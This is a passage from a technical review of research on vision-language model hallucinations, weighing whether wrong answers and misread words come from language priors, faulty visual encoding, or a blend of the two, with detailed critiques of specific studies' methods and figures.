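| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5% | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.0% | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.7% | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.066 |

The false-positive rates in the table combine the rates that Zhang and colleagues give for colour, material and state. The formula reproduces their correlations to three decimal places. The correlations would have been the same if every error had come from the language prior, because the real-image margin includes the prior's contribution. In Zhang and colleagues' decomposition, the image's contribution is the real-image margin minus the blank-image margin.

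Another of their results is also true by construction. They selected 278 colour samples in which the blank-image margin favoured "yes" and the real-image margin favoured "no", and report that none of them was a false positive. A real-image margin below zero means the model answers "no", so none of them could have been. The cases do show that a photograph can reverse the answer the model would give without one. Measuring how reliably it does so would also require counting the cases in which the blank image favoured "yes" and the photograph did not change the answer.

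The blank-image margin, which shows how a model would answer without the photograph, barely helps to predict which answers will be wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one false positive and one correct "no", the false positive has the higher margin about 62% of the time for Qwen and 54% for the other two models. Chance would give 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a classifier using only the blank-image margin was right 58.5% to 59.0% of the time, against 57.9% for always choosing the more common class. But 57.9% is the share of all test questions whose correct answer is "no" (3,597 of 6,212), so the classifier seems to have been predicting the correct answer, not the model's errors.

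The prior can matter even if its correlation with the errors is very weak. The blank-image margin is the same for every photograph paired with the same question, so it cannot explain why the model calls one denim jacket leather and not another. A prior that pushed every answer towards "yes" by the same amount would cause many errors without correlating with them.

### Weak signals and misdirected signals

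Zhang and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. For colour and state, the photograph usually moves the margin towards the right answer, but not far enough. For some materials, they argue, the visual signal is unreliable or favours the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues' correction for colour questions suggests that the language prior plays a role in the errors. They subtracted a preset multiple of the blank-image margin from the real-image margin and answered "yes" only if the result was positive. False positives on colour questions fell from 33.8% to 22.2% for Qwen, from 31.6% to 15.4% for InternVL and from 47.2% to 29.8% for LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues describe this as moving a badly placed threshold, but the quantity they subtract is their own measure of the language prior. Across 49 colour words, those with higher blank-image margins also tended to have more false positives (a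 correlation of 0.42). The correction also made the models miss more colours that were present. Judging from its accuracy and share of "yes" answers, Qwen recognised about 84% of the colours that were present before the correction and 72% after it.

For materials, however, the same correction left false positives unchanged for Qwen and InternVL, and the blank-image margin had almost no relation to the error rate across material words (0.034). For rubber, paper and leather, the estimated prior did not favour "yes" in any of the three models. Qwen nevertheless output "yes" for 44.4%, 41.9% and 26.0%, respectively, of the objects that lacked these materials.

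These are the study's best candidates for image-driven errors. The model leans towards "no" or is neutral when given a grey image, but answers "yes" when given the photograph. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the labels were at fault. They mostly were for steel, where 18 of the 20 supposed errors showed objects that looked metallic, but the rates for rubber, paper and leather did not change.

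The blank-image margin may still be lower than the true language prior. A grey rectangle contains no jacket, so "no" is a sensible answer to "Is the jacket leather?", and the model may give it because the jacket is missing. Zhang and colleagues found that grey, black, white and random-noise images gave highly correlated margins (above 0.90), and that margins from text alone agreed with the grey image for Qwen and InternVL. Those checks show that the questions keep roughly the same order. But the argument about materials depends on the margin's sign, and two sets of margins can correlate perfectly even when one is much lower than the other.

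A photograph can also cause errors through association. If a jacket appears next to a motorcycle, the model may produce the word "leather" because motorcycles and leather often appear together in its training data, without misperceiving the jacket's surface. The photograph would have caused the error in the sense that removing it removes the error, but better vision might not correct it.

Zhang and colleagues call the material failures "inversion", which is too strong even for the worst words. Qwen correctly said "no" more than half the time for each of those words, so the signal was unreliable across photographs rather than consistently reversed. Materials also had fewer false positives than colours in all three models, so the errors that best fit the image-driven account were a minority of the errors in the study.

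The study also tries to locate the failure inside Qwen by computing the yes/no margin at each layer of the language model. For each word, Zhang and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the size of the average margin by its standard deviation across photographs. For the difficult materials, the ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at layer 36, the last. They take this to mean that the model loses a good visual signal before it answers. But the ratio would also be very high if the margin at layer 17 hardly depended on the photograph, because the margin's standard deviation would be close to zero. The fall could therefore mark the point where visual information begins to affect the answer.

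Experiments that change the vision encoder provide more persuasive evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the encoder for each of six difficult materials. The average false-positive rate for those words fell from 38.1% to 23.9% in Qwen, from 44.7% to 32.8% in InternVL and from 34.2% to 26.8% in LLaVA. Overall accuracy on material questions rose slightly in all three, so the models hadn't merely learned to answer "no". Preference training confined to Qwen's language layers raised the false-positive rate by about two points. These results suggest that the visual features were part of the problem, although a change to the encoder could also compensate for a fault in a later part of the model.

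### Why contrastive decoding did not help

The study also tested two forms of contrastive decoding, which are meant to weaken the language prior. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the model's scores for the real image with its scores for a distorted one, and favours answers that the real image supports more. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) makes a similar comparison using a misleading instruction. Zhang and colleagues represent both as a subtraction:

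corrected margin = real-image margin − α × estimated prior margin

Here the positive number α sets the strength of the correction. The correction turns a wrong "yes" into a "no" only if the estimated prior is positive and large enough to cancel the real-image margin. If the real-image margin for "leather" is 1.0, the prior margin is −0.5, and α = 1, the corrected margin is 1.5, so the correction strengthens the wrong "yes".

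Zhang and colleagues report two conflicting sets of results for colour. In one, neither method changed the false-positive rate. In the other, VCD raised it from 33.8% to 38.0% for Qwen, from 31.6% to 35.6% for InternVL and from 47.2% to 51.3% for LLaVA. The set showing increases is probably correct, because it fits the accuracies and shares of "yes" answers listed beside it. For materials, the study reports no change under either method, but Qwen's accuracy and share of "yes" answers with VCD imply a false-positive rate of about 21% instead of the stated 15.7%.

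The methods failed to reduce false positives on colour in either set of figures. That counts against a simple version of the prior account, in which subtracting any estimate of the prior should help. The prior may still contribute to colour errors, because subtracting the blank-image margin with a calibrated weight did reduce them. A distorted photograph, a misleading instruction and a blank image give different estimates of the prior.

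A model that depends more on the image is not necessarily more accurate either. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) found that giving extra weight in training to tokens that depended on the image increased hallucinations in some of the setups they tested.

### Damaged documents

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, apply the visual account to documents. Their benchmark, DocHallu, covers three tasks and has 2,671 pairs of images, each an original document and a damaged version. They define a perceptual hallucination as information that a model presents as if it had seen it, although the visual evidence is missing or damaged. An example would be a model supplying the total on a receipt when a stain covers it. Perceptual hallucination is a broader category than perceptual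 confusion, in which a model misreads one mark or letter as a similar one.

All the models tested produced such hallucinations, more often for numbers than for text. This could be because the models see digits less well, or because they are guessing. The surrounding sentence often suggests a missing word but rarely a missing amount, so a model that fills every gap from its language prior would be wrong more often about numbers.

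Hwang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the errors begin. In this method, researchers run a model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then repeat the corrupted run with one component's internal values copied from the clean run. If the correct answer returns, that component carries information the corruption destroyed.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a typical way of scoring the result. A component's indirect effect is the logit gap between the correct and incorrect tokens in the patched run, minus the same gap in the corrupted run. A large positive value means that restoring this one component brings back much of the preference for the correct token.

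The patching results in DocHallu strongly linked hallucinations to errors introduced in the vision encoder, which the decoder could then pass on and amplify. The encoder's role follows partly from the experiment's design, because the two members of a pair differ only in the image and any difference in the model's answers must enter through the encoder. Restoring the encoder's output in full would undo the error even if the decoder had filled the gap by guessing. The amplification in the decoder is more informative about the dispute because it suggests that both parts of the model contribute to the same error.

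Patching gives a different result when the image is clear but contradicts the model's prior knowledge. In the five VLMs studied in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), the answer from the image appeared earlier in the network, and prior knowledge overrode it later. The models resolved the conflict in a range of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through. These results do not necessarily contradict DocHallu, because Hwang and colleagues destroyed visual evidence, while this experiment left it intact and made it conflict with prior knowledge.

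It is hard to tell from damaged documents which account is right. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) studies degraded documents, and its remedy is to make models put visual evidence ahead of linguistic priors. But when the ink is gone, the image fails to supply the word and the language prior supplies a replacement, so either account can explain the error.

### Language, image and joint priors

Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, a dataset for detecting hallucinations, offer definitions that could separate these causes. Let Q be the question, I the image, A the correct answer and H the wrong one. They distinguish three priors:

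- Language prior: P(H | Q) > P(A | Q). The text alone makes the wrong answer more likely.
- Image prior: P(H | I) > P(A | I). The visual context alone makes it more likely.
- Language-image prior: P(H | I, Q) > P(A | I, Q). The two together do so.

The last condition holds whenever the model prefers the wrong answer after receiving both inputs, so by itself it describes the error without explaining it. If the first condition also holds, meaning that the text alone favours the correct answer, then adding the image has reversed the model's preference. The errors that Zhang and colleagues report on leather, rubber and paper have this pattern, if the grey image is a fair substitute for no image.

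An image prior also differs from poor perception. *HalLoc* describes a related bias in which a model shown a lemon and an eggplant calls the lemon purple. The model may have recognised the fruit and the colour correctly but attached the colour to the wrong object.

To show that such biases exist, Park and colleagues asked yes/no questions that targeted either language or image priors. The correct answer was "yes" for half of them. On attributes, accuracy was 47% for the language questions and 52% for the image questions. On scenes it was 35% and 33%, and the model answered "yes" about 80% of the time. Performance was poor on both sets, and the differences between them are too small and inconsistent to show which prior matters more. The number of examples in each category of the dataset can't be used to settle this either. GPT-4 inserted the wrong answers into existing texts, so the counts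 reflect how the researchers built the dataset, not how often VLMs make each error.

### From attributes to printed words

The attribute study makes it plausible that an image can lead a model to an answer that its language prior doesn't favour. The same may not be true when a model replaces a legible word, because the tasks differ in important ways.

A yes/no question provides little context for predicting the answer from language alone. In a transcription, dozens of earlier words may help predict the next one, so a weak language prior in Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't imply a weak prior in the middle of a sentence. Xu and colleagues themselves expect language to have more influence on longer outputs, and their results are consistent with this. They trained LLaVA to match objects more closely with their visual features, which raised its accuracy on the hardest POPE questions from 77.9%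 to 84.1%, but the share of its detailed captions that mentioned an absent object fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%.

The yes/no format also adds a bias. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B said absent objects were present, yet answered almost perfectly when given a choice such as "is this a lamp or a dog?". Some false positives in these studies may therefore reflect a general tendency to say "yes". A model transcribing a page has no such default answer and must choose each word from a large vocabulary.

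The visual evidence also differs. Leather and imitation leather can look identical in a photograph, and a damaged document may have lost the relevant marks, but a clearly printed word leaves little doubt about its letters. If the cause of an error on such a word is purely visual, the encoder must have passed on a signal that fits another word better. That could happen when the encoder compresses a whole page into a few dozen visual tokens. It is less likely at normal resolution, where current VLMs copy most product codes and random strings correctly.

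The visual account is strongest for similar-looking words, as when "Squeaker" is read as "Square" or, in an example from Shu and colleagues, "MMOTEL" is read as "MOTEL", because the image partly supports the wrong reading. But in both cases the wrong reading is also the more ordinary word, so the language prior favours it too, and we can't tell from the error alone which influence was decisive.

In a clearer case, the printed word would be legible and fit its sentence well, but the model would replace it with a less expected one. The language prior would then favour the printed word, so the image would be the more likely source of the error. The Latin letters that VLMs sometimes write in Greek words come close to this case. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured high image gain for these letters and for the whole-word errors of Qwen3-VL-8B.

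## The case that image and language expectations are weighed together

The third view treats the first two as the ends of one range. The weaker the visual evidence, the more the output depends on language expectations. A model usually transcribes an unlikely word correctly when the print is crisp, but if the ink is faded, it may substitute a likelier word that looks similar.

### Splitting an error into two parts

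Image gain makes it possible to calculate how much each side contributed to an error. Let w be the word on the page and w' the wrong word that the model wrote. Rearranging the definition of gain gives

log p(w | image) = gain(w) + log p(w | no image)

The same holds for w'. Subtracting the equation for w from the equation for w' gives

log p(w' | image) − log p(w | image) = [gain(w') − gain(w)] + [log p(w' | no image) − log p(w | no image)]

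The prompt and the earlier text are the same in every term. The left-hand side is positive when the model, given the image, assigns a higher probability to the wrong word than to the right one. The first bracket measures how the image shifts the model's preference between the two words. It is positive if the shift is toward the wrong word and negative if it is toward the right one. The second bracket is the prior, the model's preference without the image.

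Three invented cases show how the two can combine. The probabilities in each pair are for w' first and then w.

| Case | Without the image | With the image | Gain of w' | Gain of w | Image's push | Prior's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 and 0.001 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 1.61 | 5.70 | −4.09 | +4.61 |
| B | 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 6.40 | 3.00 | +3.40 | −2.30 |
| C | 0.50 and 0.01 | 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.56 | −3.46 | +3.91 |

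Case A is prior override, although it looks like an image-driven error because the image made the wrong word five times as likely. The image also made the right word 300 times as likely, so it favoured the right word by 60 to 1. The wrong word won only because the text alone had favoured it by 100 to 1.

Case B is an image-driven error, because the image favoured the wrong word by 30 to 1 while the text favoured the right one by 10 to 1.

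In case C, the image raised the right word 35-fold, which was almost enough to overcome the prior. The model seems to have ignored the image only because the wrong word, which it wrote, gained just 0.10. The cause is the same as in case A, although the written words gained very different amounts.

The gain of the written word alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause of the error. Suppose the right word in case A had started at 0.30 instead of 0.001. The image would then have left its probability unchanged, and the error would be image-driven, but the wrong word's gain would still be 1.61 and the final probabilities would still be 0.50 and 0.30.

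The identity is true by arithmetic for every model, so it isn't evidence that models weigh anything. The weighing view also claims that the image's push shrinks gradually as the visual evidence weakens, and that the size of the push does not depend on the strength of the prior. Either claim could be false. Both would be true of a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly. Its image push would equal log [P(image | w') / P(image | w)], which measures how much better the image fits w' than w.

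### Text that contradicts the image

Much of the evidence that VLMs weigh image and language expectations together comes from experiments in which a text and an image support different answers. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs an image, a question and a short text that GPT-4o had written to support a wrong answer. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors, but Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about everyday photographs still fell from 85.5% to 50.8%, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's fell from 79.5% to 28.7%.

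Deng and colleagues also calculated a text preference ratio for questions on which a model's image-only and text-only answers differ. Among the model's responses that match one of those two answers, the ratio is the share that match the text-only answer. When photographs were paired with misleading text, it ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They call the general tendency to favor the text "blind faith in text".

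Their more detailed results suggest that the preference depends on the task and on how certain the model is. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was 3% when the task was to recognise the brand behind a web page, 29% for photographs, 37% for documents and 70% for mathematical problems. Deng and colleagues also sorted the questions by the model's certainty, measured as the probability it gave its answer when it had only the text or only the image. Models tended to follow the text when they were certain about the text and uncertain about the image, and the image in the opposite case. When both certainties were low, they often gave a third answer. That fits the weighing view, since neither source then supports its answer strongly enough to rule out others.

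Factors other than the strength of the evidence also had an influence. Placing the text before the image increased Phi3.5's preference for the text, although the order adds no evidence. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with no added text fell by two points. The training evidently did not improve the model's vision much, so it must mainly have changed how much weight the model gave to the image and the text.

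Sorting existing questions by certainty is an imperfect test, because images that a model finds easy may differ from hard ones in other ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the difficulty directly in *When Modalities Conflict*. They made a coloured shape harder to identify by shrinking it or partly covering it, and made the contradicting text harder by replacing a plain statement with a riddle, such as that the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. In all six models, the chance of following the text fell smoothly as the model became less certain about the text relative to the image. The models differed in the relative certainty at which they followed each source equally often. The Qwen models leaned towards the image, and the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

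A smooth curve could still hide a simpler rule. If a model always followed its more confident source, an average over many examples would also shift gradually. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, compared the two possibilities. They used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, each with a passage that contradicted the image. They blurred the image to six degrees and replaced random words of the passage to six degrees, which gave 36 combinations. For four models, they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer with neither source, with each source alone and with both. Their model of the last measurement is

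log-odds with both = prior + β_T × (evidence from the passage) + β_V × (evidence from the image)

The evidence from a source is how far that source alone moves the log-odds from the prior. For the image, this is the first bracket of the identity above, apart from an adjustment for answer length. The weights β_T and β_V are the same for every example in a dataset.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using only the conditions in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict answers in the 25 combinations in which both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. The rule of following the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. Adding a term that let the strength of one source alter the influence of the other improved the fit by at most 0.1 points. The weights also predicted answers nearly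 as well as freshly fitted ones when the researchers damaged the sources differently, by blacking out parts of the image and making the passage less relevant. These results are strong evidence that the models blend the two sources.

It also offers a different explanation for the "blind faith" result. On undamaged inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, presumably because the answer is written explicitly in the passage. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave more weight to visual evidence, but a strong enough passage could still outweigh the image.

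Barua and colleagues, though, treated the passage as evidence, which is not quite the same as a language prior. They measured the prior from the question alone and did not vary it independently. In Qwen3.5-4B, the prior had only about 53% to 66% of the weight that Bayes' rule implies.

Models also adjust less than they ideally should. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared six VLMs with an ideal observer, which weights each source by its reliability. The models ranked the sources in the right order, but their weights changed at only 11% to 82% of the ideal rate, and many answers copied the text.

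### Miscounting after a false prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of counting, both supports the weighing view and raises a difficulty for it. The researchers asked three VLMs how many objects of a given kind were in an image, and kept the images that each model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the image contained, for example "Describe the four waterlilies" when there were three. The false number strengthened the prior for a wrong answer without changing the image.

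With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true number. They followed the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when the prompt was off by only one. With more than four objects, they followed it more and more often, up to 80% or 90% of the time.

The models' confidence fell at about the same point. Even when they answered the neutral question correctly, they gave the true number a lower probability for larger groups and gave neighbouring numbers more. A correct count can therefore be easy to change. A model that gives "seven" a probability of 0.4 and "eight" 0.3 will answer "seven", but a prompt that slightly favours "eight" is enough to change its answer. Baseline probability (presumably that of the prompted number, since the correlations are positive) correlated with following the prompt at 0.46 in Janus-Pro and 0.37 in Qwen2-VL, but only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision.

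If the model weighed the prompt against the image, it should reject a wildly wrong number more easily than a slightly wrong one. It did so for small groups, but above four objects the size of the discrepancy stopped mattering, which is a difficulty for this account. A model readily described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine. Visual uncertainty cannot plausibly explain an error that large, so in these cases the model seems to have copied the number from the prompt with little use of the image.

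The researchers found attention heads that do this copying. An attention head is a small component that moves information between positions in the model's context. To find them, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average value, which removes the information specific to that input, and looked for heads whose removal restored the true number. They then disabled three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

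| Model | Followed the prompt, before | After | Gave the true number, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers had little effect. Accuracy on the neutral counting question changed by about one point in two models and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. When a prompt named the wrong colour for an object, disabling the targeted heads also cut the share of answers that repeated that colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

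Many of the heads were in the first layer of the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which use the same language model with different vision encoders, shared five of their top ten heads. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination* concludes that the errors come from copying the prompt and not from failures of visual perception.

The ablation shows that the prompt's number reached the answer through these heads, and that the model had enough visual information to give the true number in most cases. But the model could still have been weighing the image against the prompt, because removing the prompt's influence would let the image determine the answer even if the two had been almost equally strong. Weaker visual evidence is the obvious explanation for the rise in errors with larger groups. The results best fit a mixture in which the image limits copying from the prompt when the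 count is clear, and largely stops doing so once the count becomes uncertain.

### Can the view be wrong?

A critic could say that a view that allows any mixture of image and prior can fit every error. A wrong word is attributed to the image if it resembles the printed word and to the prior if it suits the sentence, and most whole-word substitutions meet both conditions. The identity makes this problem worse because its two brackets always add up to the right total.

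The view that models weigh the image together with language expectations predicts how errors should change with conditions. If a page is blurred but its text stays the same, a model that weighs both should make more errors, and the additional ones should mostly be words that the context or the language favours. If the model ignored the image, blur would make no difference. If the errors were purely visual, blur would produce more of them but would not shift them towards expected words. At a fixed level of legibility, a model that weighs both should also replace rare words more often than common ones.

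### Errors as text becomes harder to read

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) ran the closest test of the first prediction in *When VLMs Trust Context*. They generated 781 scenes, each with a misspelled word whose normal spelling a reader would expect from the surroundings, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models for the text inside a red outline and sorted the answers into faithful copies, normal spellings and other errors. They then blurred the word and asked again.

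All 15 models wrote the normal spelling more often after the blur. The rate rose from 8.5% to 20.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and from 19.5% to 40.2% for GPT-5.5, but only from 58.5% to 60.5% for InternVL3-38B, which already rewrote most of the words. On average across the models, faithful copies fell by 12.6 percentage points, normal spellings rose by 10.6 and other errors rose by only 2.0. About five sixths of the lost copies therefore became the expected word, as the weighing view predicts. However, these are repaired typos, and most would be too close to the printed string to count as whole-word substitutions under Karamolegkou and colleagues' definition.

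Cheng and colleagues also varied the expectation without changing the letters, by turning everything outside the red outline grey in the unblurred images. They tested four of the models this way. The rate of normal spellings fell from 29.6% to 11.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 44.4% to 24.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, with smaller drops for the other two. So the scene had strengthened the expectation, but a preference for the normal spelling remained without it.

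This result complicates the identity. The dolphin is part of the image, so its support for "dolphin" counts toward the image's push, even though it works as an expectation about the word. If the dolphin outweighs the letters, the error counts as image-driven under the identity, but sharper vision might not correct it, as with the jacket called leather because of a nearby motorcycle. A scanned page of plain text has less scenery, but a letterhead or a neighbouring photograph could have the same effect.

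Reasoning before answering can also affect a model's output. The versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning first gave the normal spelling more often than the ordinary versions, by 18.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 16.9 at 32 billion, though not at 235 billion. In one case, the 8-billion version's reasoning included the printed "uher", then text questioning that spelling, and ended with "usher". The ordinary version copied "uher" correctly.

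Lower resolution has a similar effect to blur. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compares accuracy on ordinary text and on text with shuffled characters as the input shrinks from 1,288 to 448 pixels. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a document-specialised VLM, the gap grew from 3.6 to 31.0 percentage points. DeepSeek-OCR's losses on absurd words similarly grew with fewer visual tokens.

MonkeyOCRv2 also varies the quality of the visual information while keeping the resolution fixed. In one of the two versions it compares, the vision encoder was also trained to reconstruct the page from its visual tokens, which encourages it to preserve the strokes of the letters. At 448 pixels, that version read 72.1% of the shuffled text correctly, against 55.4% for the other. On ordinary text the difference was much smaller, 87.4% against 84.7%. Better visual information thus cut the gap between ordinary and shuffled text from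 29.3 points to 15.3. As the paper acknowledges, shuffled text is also unusual input, so the gap is not a pure measure of reliance on language.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether clarity and expectation act independently, using their images that defy expectation. They fitted the formula

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (prior strength) + c

Clarity here is a number that falls as blur or noise increases, and prior strength is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without the image. Both a and b were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. When the blur was set at the image size the model receives, the strongest blur reduced the image's win rate by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Blurring the full-size picture had little effect on models that shrink their input, which removed most of the blur. In three LLaVA models,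 adding a phrase that strengthened or weakened the prior also moved the answers in the predicted direction.

These effects are consistent but small. Clarity and prior strength together explained 3% to 10% of the deviance (a measure of prediction error) in new cases. In pairs of cases where one output followed the image and the other followed the prior, the formula ranked the two correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

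Barua and colleagues' predictions were far better, probably in part because they measured how much each image changed each model's answer. The degree of blur is a cruder measure, since the same blur can erase a small object and leave a large one recognisable. The two scores are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that researchers can use the weighing view to predict individual answers if they measure the evidence in each image, but only broad trends if they know just the degree of blur.

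### Common words and rare ones

Evidence on word frequency is more limited. A first step is to test whether misread letters produce real words more often than chance would. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) compared each word a system had misspelled with 20 random alterations of the correct word, each with the same number of letter changes. In English handwriting, 57% of the general VLMs' letter errors formed another real word, against 14% of the random alterations. In German handwriting, the figures were 45% and 4%. Traditional recognisers stayed close to chance, and in German the figure was 5% for both their letter errors and the random alterations.

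The random changes are an imperfect baseline because they ignore which letters look alike. But traditional recognisers also confuse similar letters, and their errors rarely formed words. The VLMs' preference for real words therefore probably comes from language expectations, while the printed letters limit which words the models output.

*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) looks at frequency more directly. In samples of 50 wrong readings per script, 94% of the English errors and 92% of the Chinese errors replaced the text with something more familiar. "VEICHLES" became "VEHICLES", and "Boerien" became "Experience". In Chinese, common characters replaced rarer ones that looked similar. The Japanese and Arabic errors were mostly empty or cut-off readings, which a preference for common words doesn't explain.

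The high percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the samples came from rare text and almost any mistake on a rare word produces a more common one. A fairer test would print rare and common words that look about equally similar to each other, at the same legibility, and count the replacements in both directions.

One of the Chinese examples also shows that frequency and context can favour different characters. The recogniser changed 国际特赦组织, Amnesty International's Chinese name, to 国际特款组织, which replaces "amnesty" with something like "special fund". The new character is more common and looks similar, but the rest of the name strongly favours the original. A prior based on the whole phrase should have prevented this error, so a test of the weighing view has to measure the prior at the point where the model writes the wrong word.

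## Do wrong words depend less on the image? Measurements in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues measured image gain, the effect of the image on each token's log-probability, in VLM transcriptions of Ancient Greek and Arabic. If fluent wrong words come from the language prior, their tokens should have lower gains than those of misread accents and other small marks.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, covered only Greek. It found that the image had little influence on the fluent errors of a VLM specialised in OCR, but a large influence on those of two general-purpose VLMs. The revised version added Arabic, where this contrast did not appear, and now presents it as a finding about Greek.

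### The pages and the systems

The Greek material is 90 scanned pages from 30 critical editions, which print an ancient text with notes on how its manuscripts differ. The pages mix Greek with Latin, have notes and numbers in the margins, and mark accents and breathings over the letters. VLMs have probably seen far less Ancient Greek than English in training, so they should be less able to predict its words from context. The Arabic material is 3,197 lines of text, though the results for some systems cover 3,217.

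The study compares five VLMs with the traditional recognisers Tesseract and Kraken, each using a model trained for the script. Kraken had an advantage on the Greek scans because its model was trained on critical editions of the same kind, and because the researchers gave it the correct position of every line, so it did not have to work out the layout.

| System | Type | Median CER | Median WER | WER divided by CER |
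|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Traditional | 4.1% | 11.7% | 2.9 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 7.5% | 23.7% | 3.2 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | Specialised VLM | 4.1% | 17.8% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General VLM | 5.1% | 22.3% | 4.4 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised VLM | 6.4% | 26.3% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Specialised VLM | 6.7% | 26.2% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General VLM | 8.0% | 34.0% | 4.3 |

LightOnOCR matched Kraken's CER on the Greek pages but got one and a half times as many words wrong. All the VLMs had a higher ratio of WER to CER than the traditional recognisers, because their mistakes were small and spread across many words. Diacritics (accents and similar marks) accounted for between 37% and 57% of errors, depending on the VLM. Ignoring them lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's median WER from 34.0% to 17.6%.

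Image size may be part of the reason. The researchers shrank large pages to about a million pixels before giving them to the VLMs. A page of ordinary proportions then measures roughly 840 by 1,190 pixels, so an accent may be only a few pixels high.

### How often the wrong word is a real word

Karamolegkou and colleagues checked whether the VLMs' whole-word substitutions were real Greek words by removing the accents and breathings and looking up each wrong word in a list of 19,901 forms. The VLMs' substitutions were real words more often than those of the traditional recognisers, which more often produced non-Greek strings or split and merged words in the wrong places. A language prior would have this effect.

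However, the list contains only forms from the transcriptions of the researchers' own corpus. A single Greek verb can have hundreds of forms, so some strings they count as non-words are probably real words.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for chance, and real-word rates can mislead without one. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, 14% of general VLMs' letter errors in printed English formed another real word, against 18% for traditional recognisers. Random changes to the words each group had misread formed real words 5% of the time for the VLMs and 22% for the recognisers. These chance rates differ because the systems evidently misread different words, and some words are much easier to turn into another real word. The VLMs therefore produced real words nearly three times as often as chance would, while the recognisers did so slightly less often than chance, although their raw rate was higher.

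The same paper supports the Greek result with Arabic handwriting, where 22% of general VLMs' letter errors formed another real word, compared with 2% of random changes. It tested different VLMs than Karamolegkou and colleagues did, so the preference for real words does not depend on their choice of models.

When the wrong word is a real word, most of its letters can still come from the page, as when a VLM in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* wrote "has" for "had".

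### Scrambled Greek

Karamolegkou and colleagues next altered the text itself, as Liang and colleagues had done in English. They typeset altered versions of 22 Ancient Greek prose documents as clean pages. In one series they moved whole words without changing the spelling, and in the other they moved letters but kept the word boundaries. Each series ranged from small changes, such as swaps affecting 5% of the words, to complete disorder.

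In the most extreme letter condition, the researchers shuffled all the letters of a sentence and regrouped them into words of the original lengths. In English, "the old ship sank" could become "kho tse pani dhls". They compared each transcription with the scrambled text, ignoring spaces and diacritics. They left out two-column pages because some systems read the columns in the wrong order.

Completely scrambling the letters raised the VLMs' CER by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points and the traditional recognisers' by 2.8 to 6.1, according to the revised version. The May version reported a much larger maximum increase for the VLMs, with Qwen3-VL-2B rising from 14% to 82%, but almost the same figures for the recognisers. In both versions, CER rose about twice as much for the least affected VLM as for the most affected recogniser.

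Completely disordering the words had little effect, raising no VLM's CER by more than five points in the May version. On clean print, these models read nearly as well when the sentence made no sense, as long as each word was real. That counts against the idea that they choose words mainly to fit the sentence. It is less informative about faded or crowded pages, where the view that models weigh both the image and the context predicts that context matters more.

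The letter results fit a preference for real words, but they do not show that the VLMs were "repairing" the text. The original words could not be restored from the printed strings, because their letters had been moved to other words. CER also counts every departure from the printed string the same, whether the model wrote a real word or another meaningless string. The researchers acknowledge that unfamiliar letter sequences may also be harder for a VLM to encode, and they used image gain to separate these explanations.

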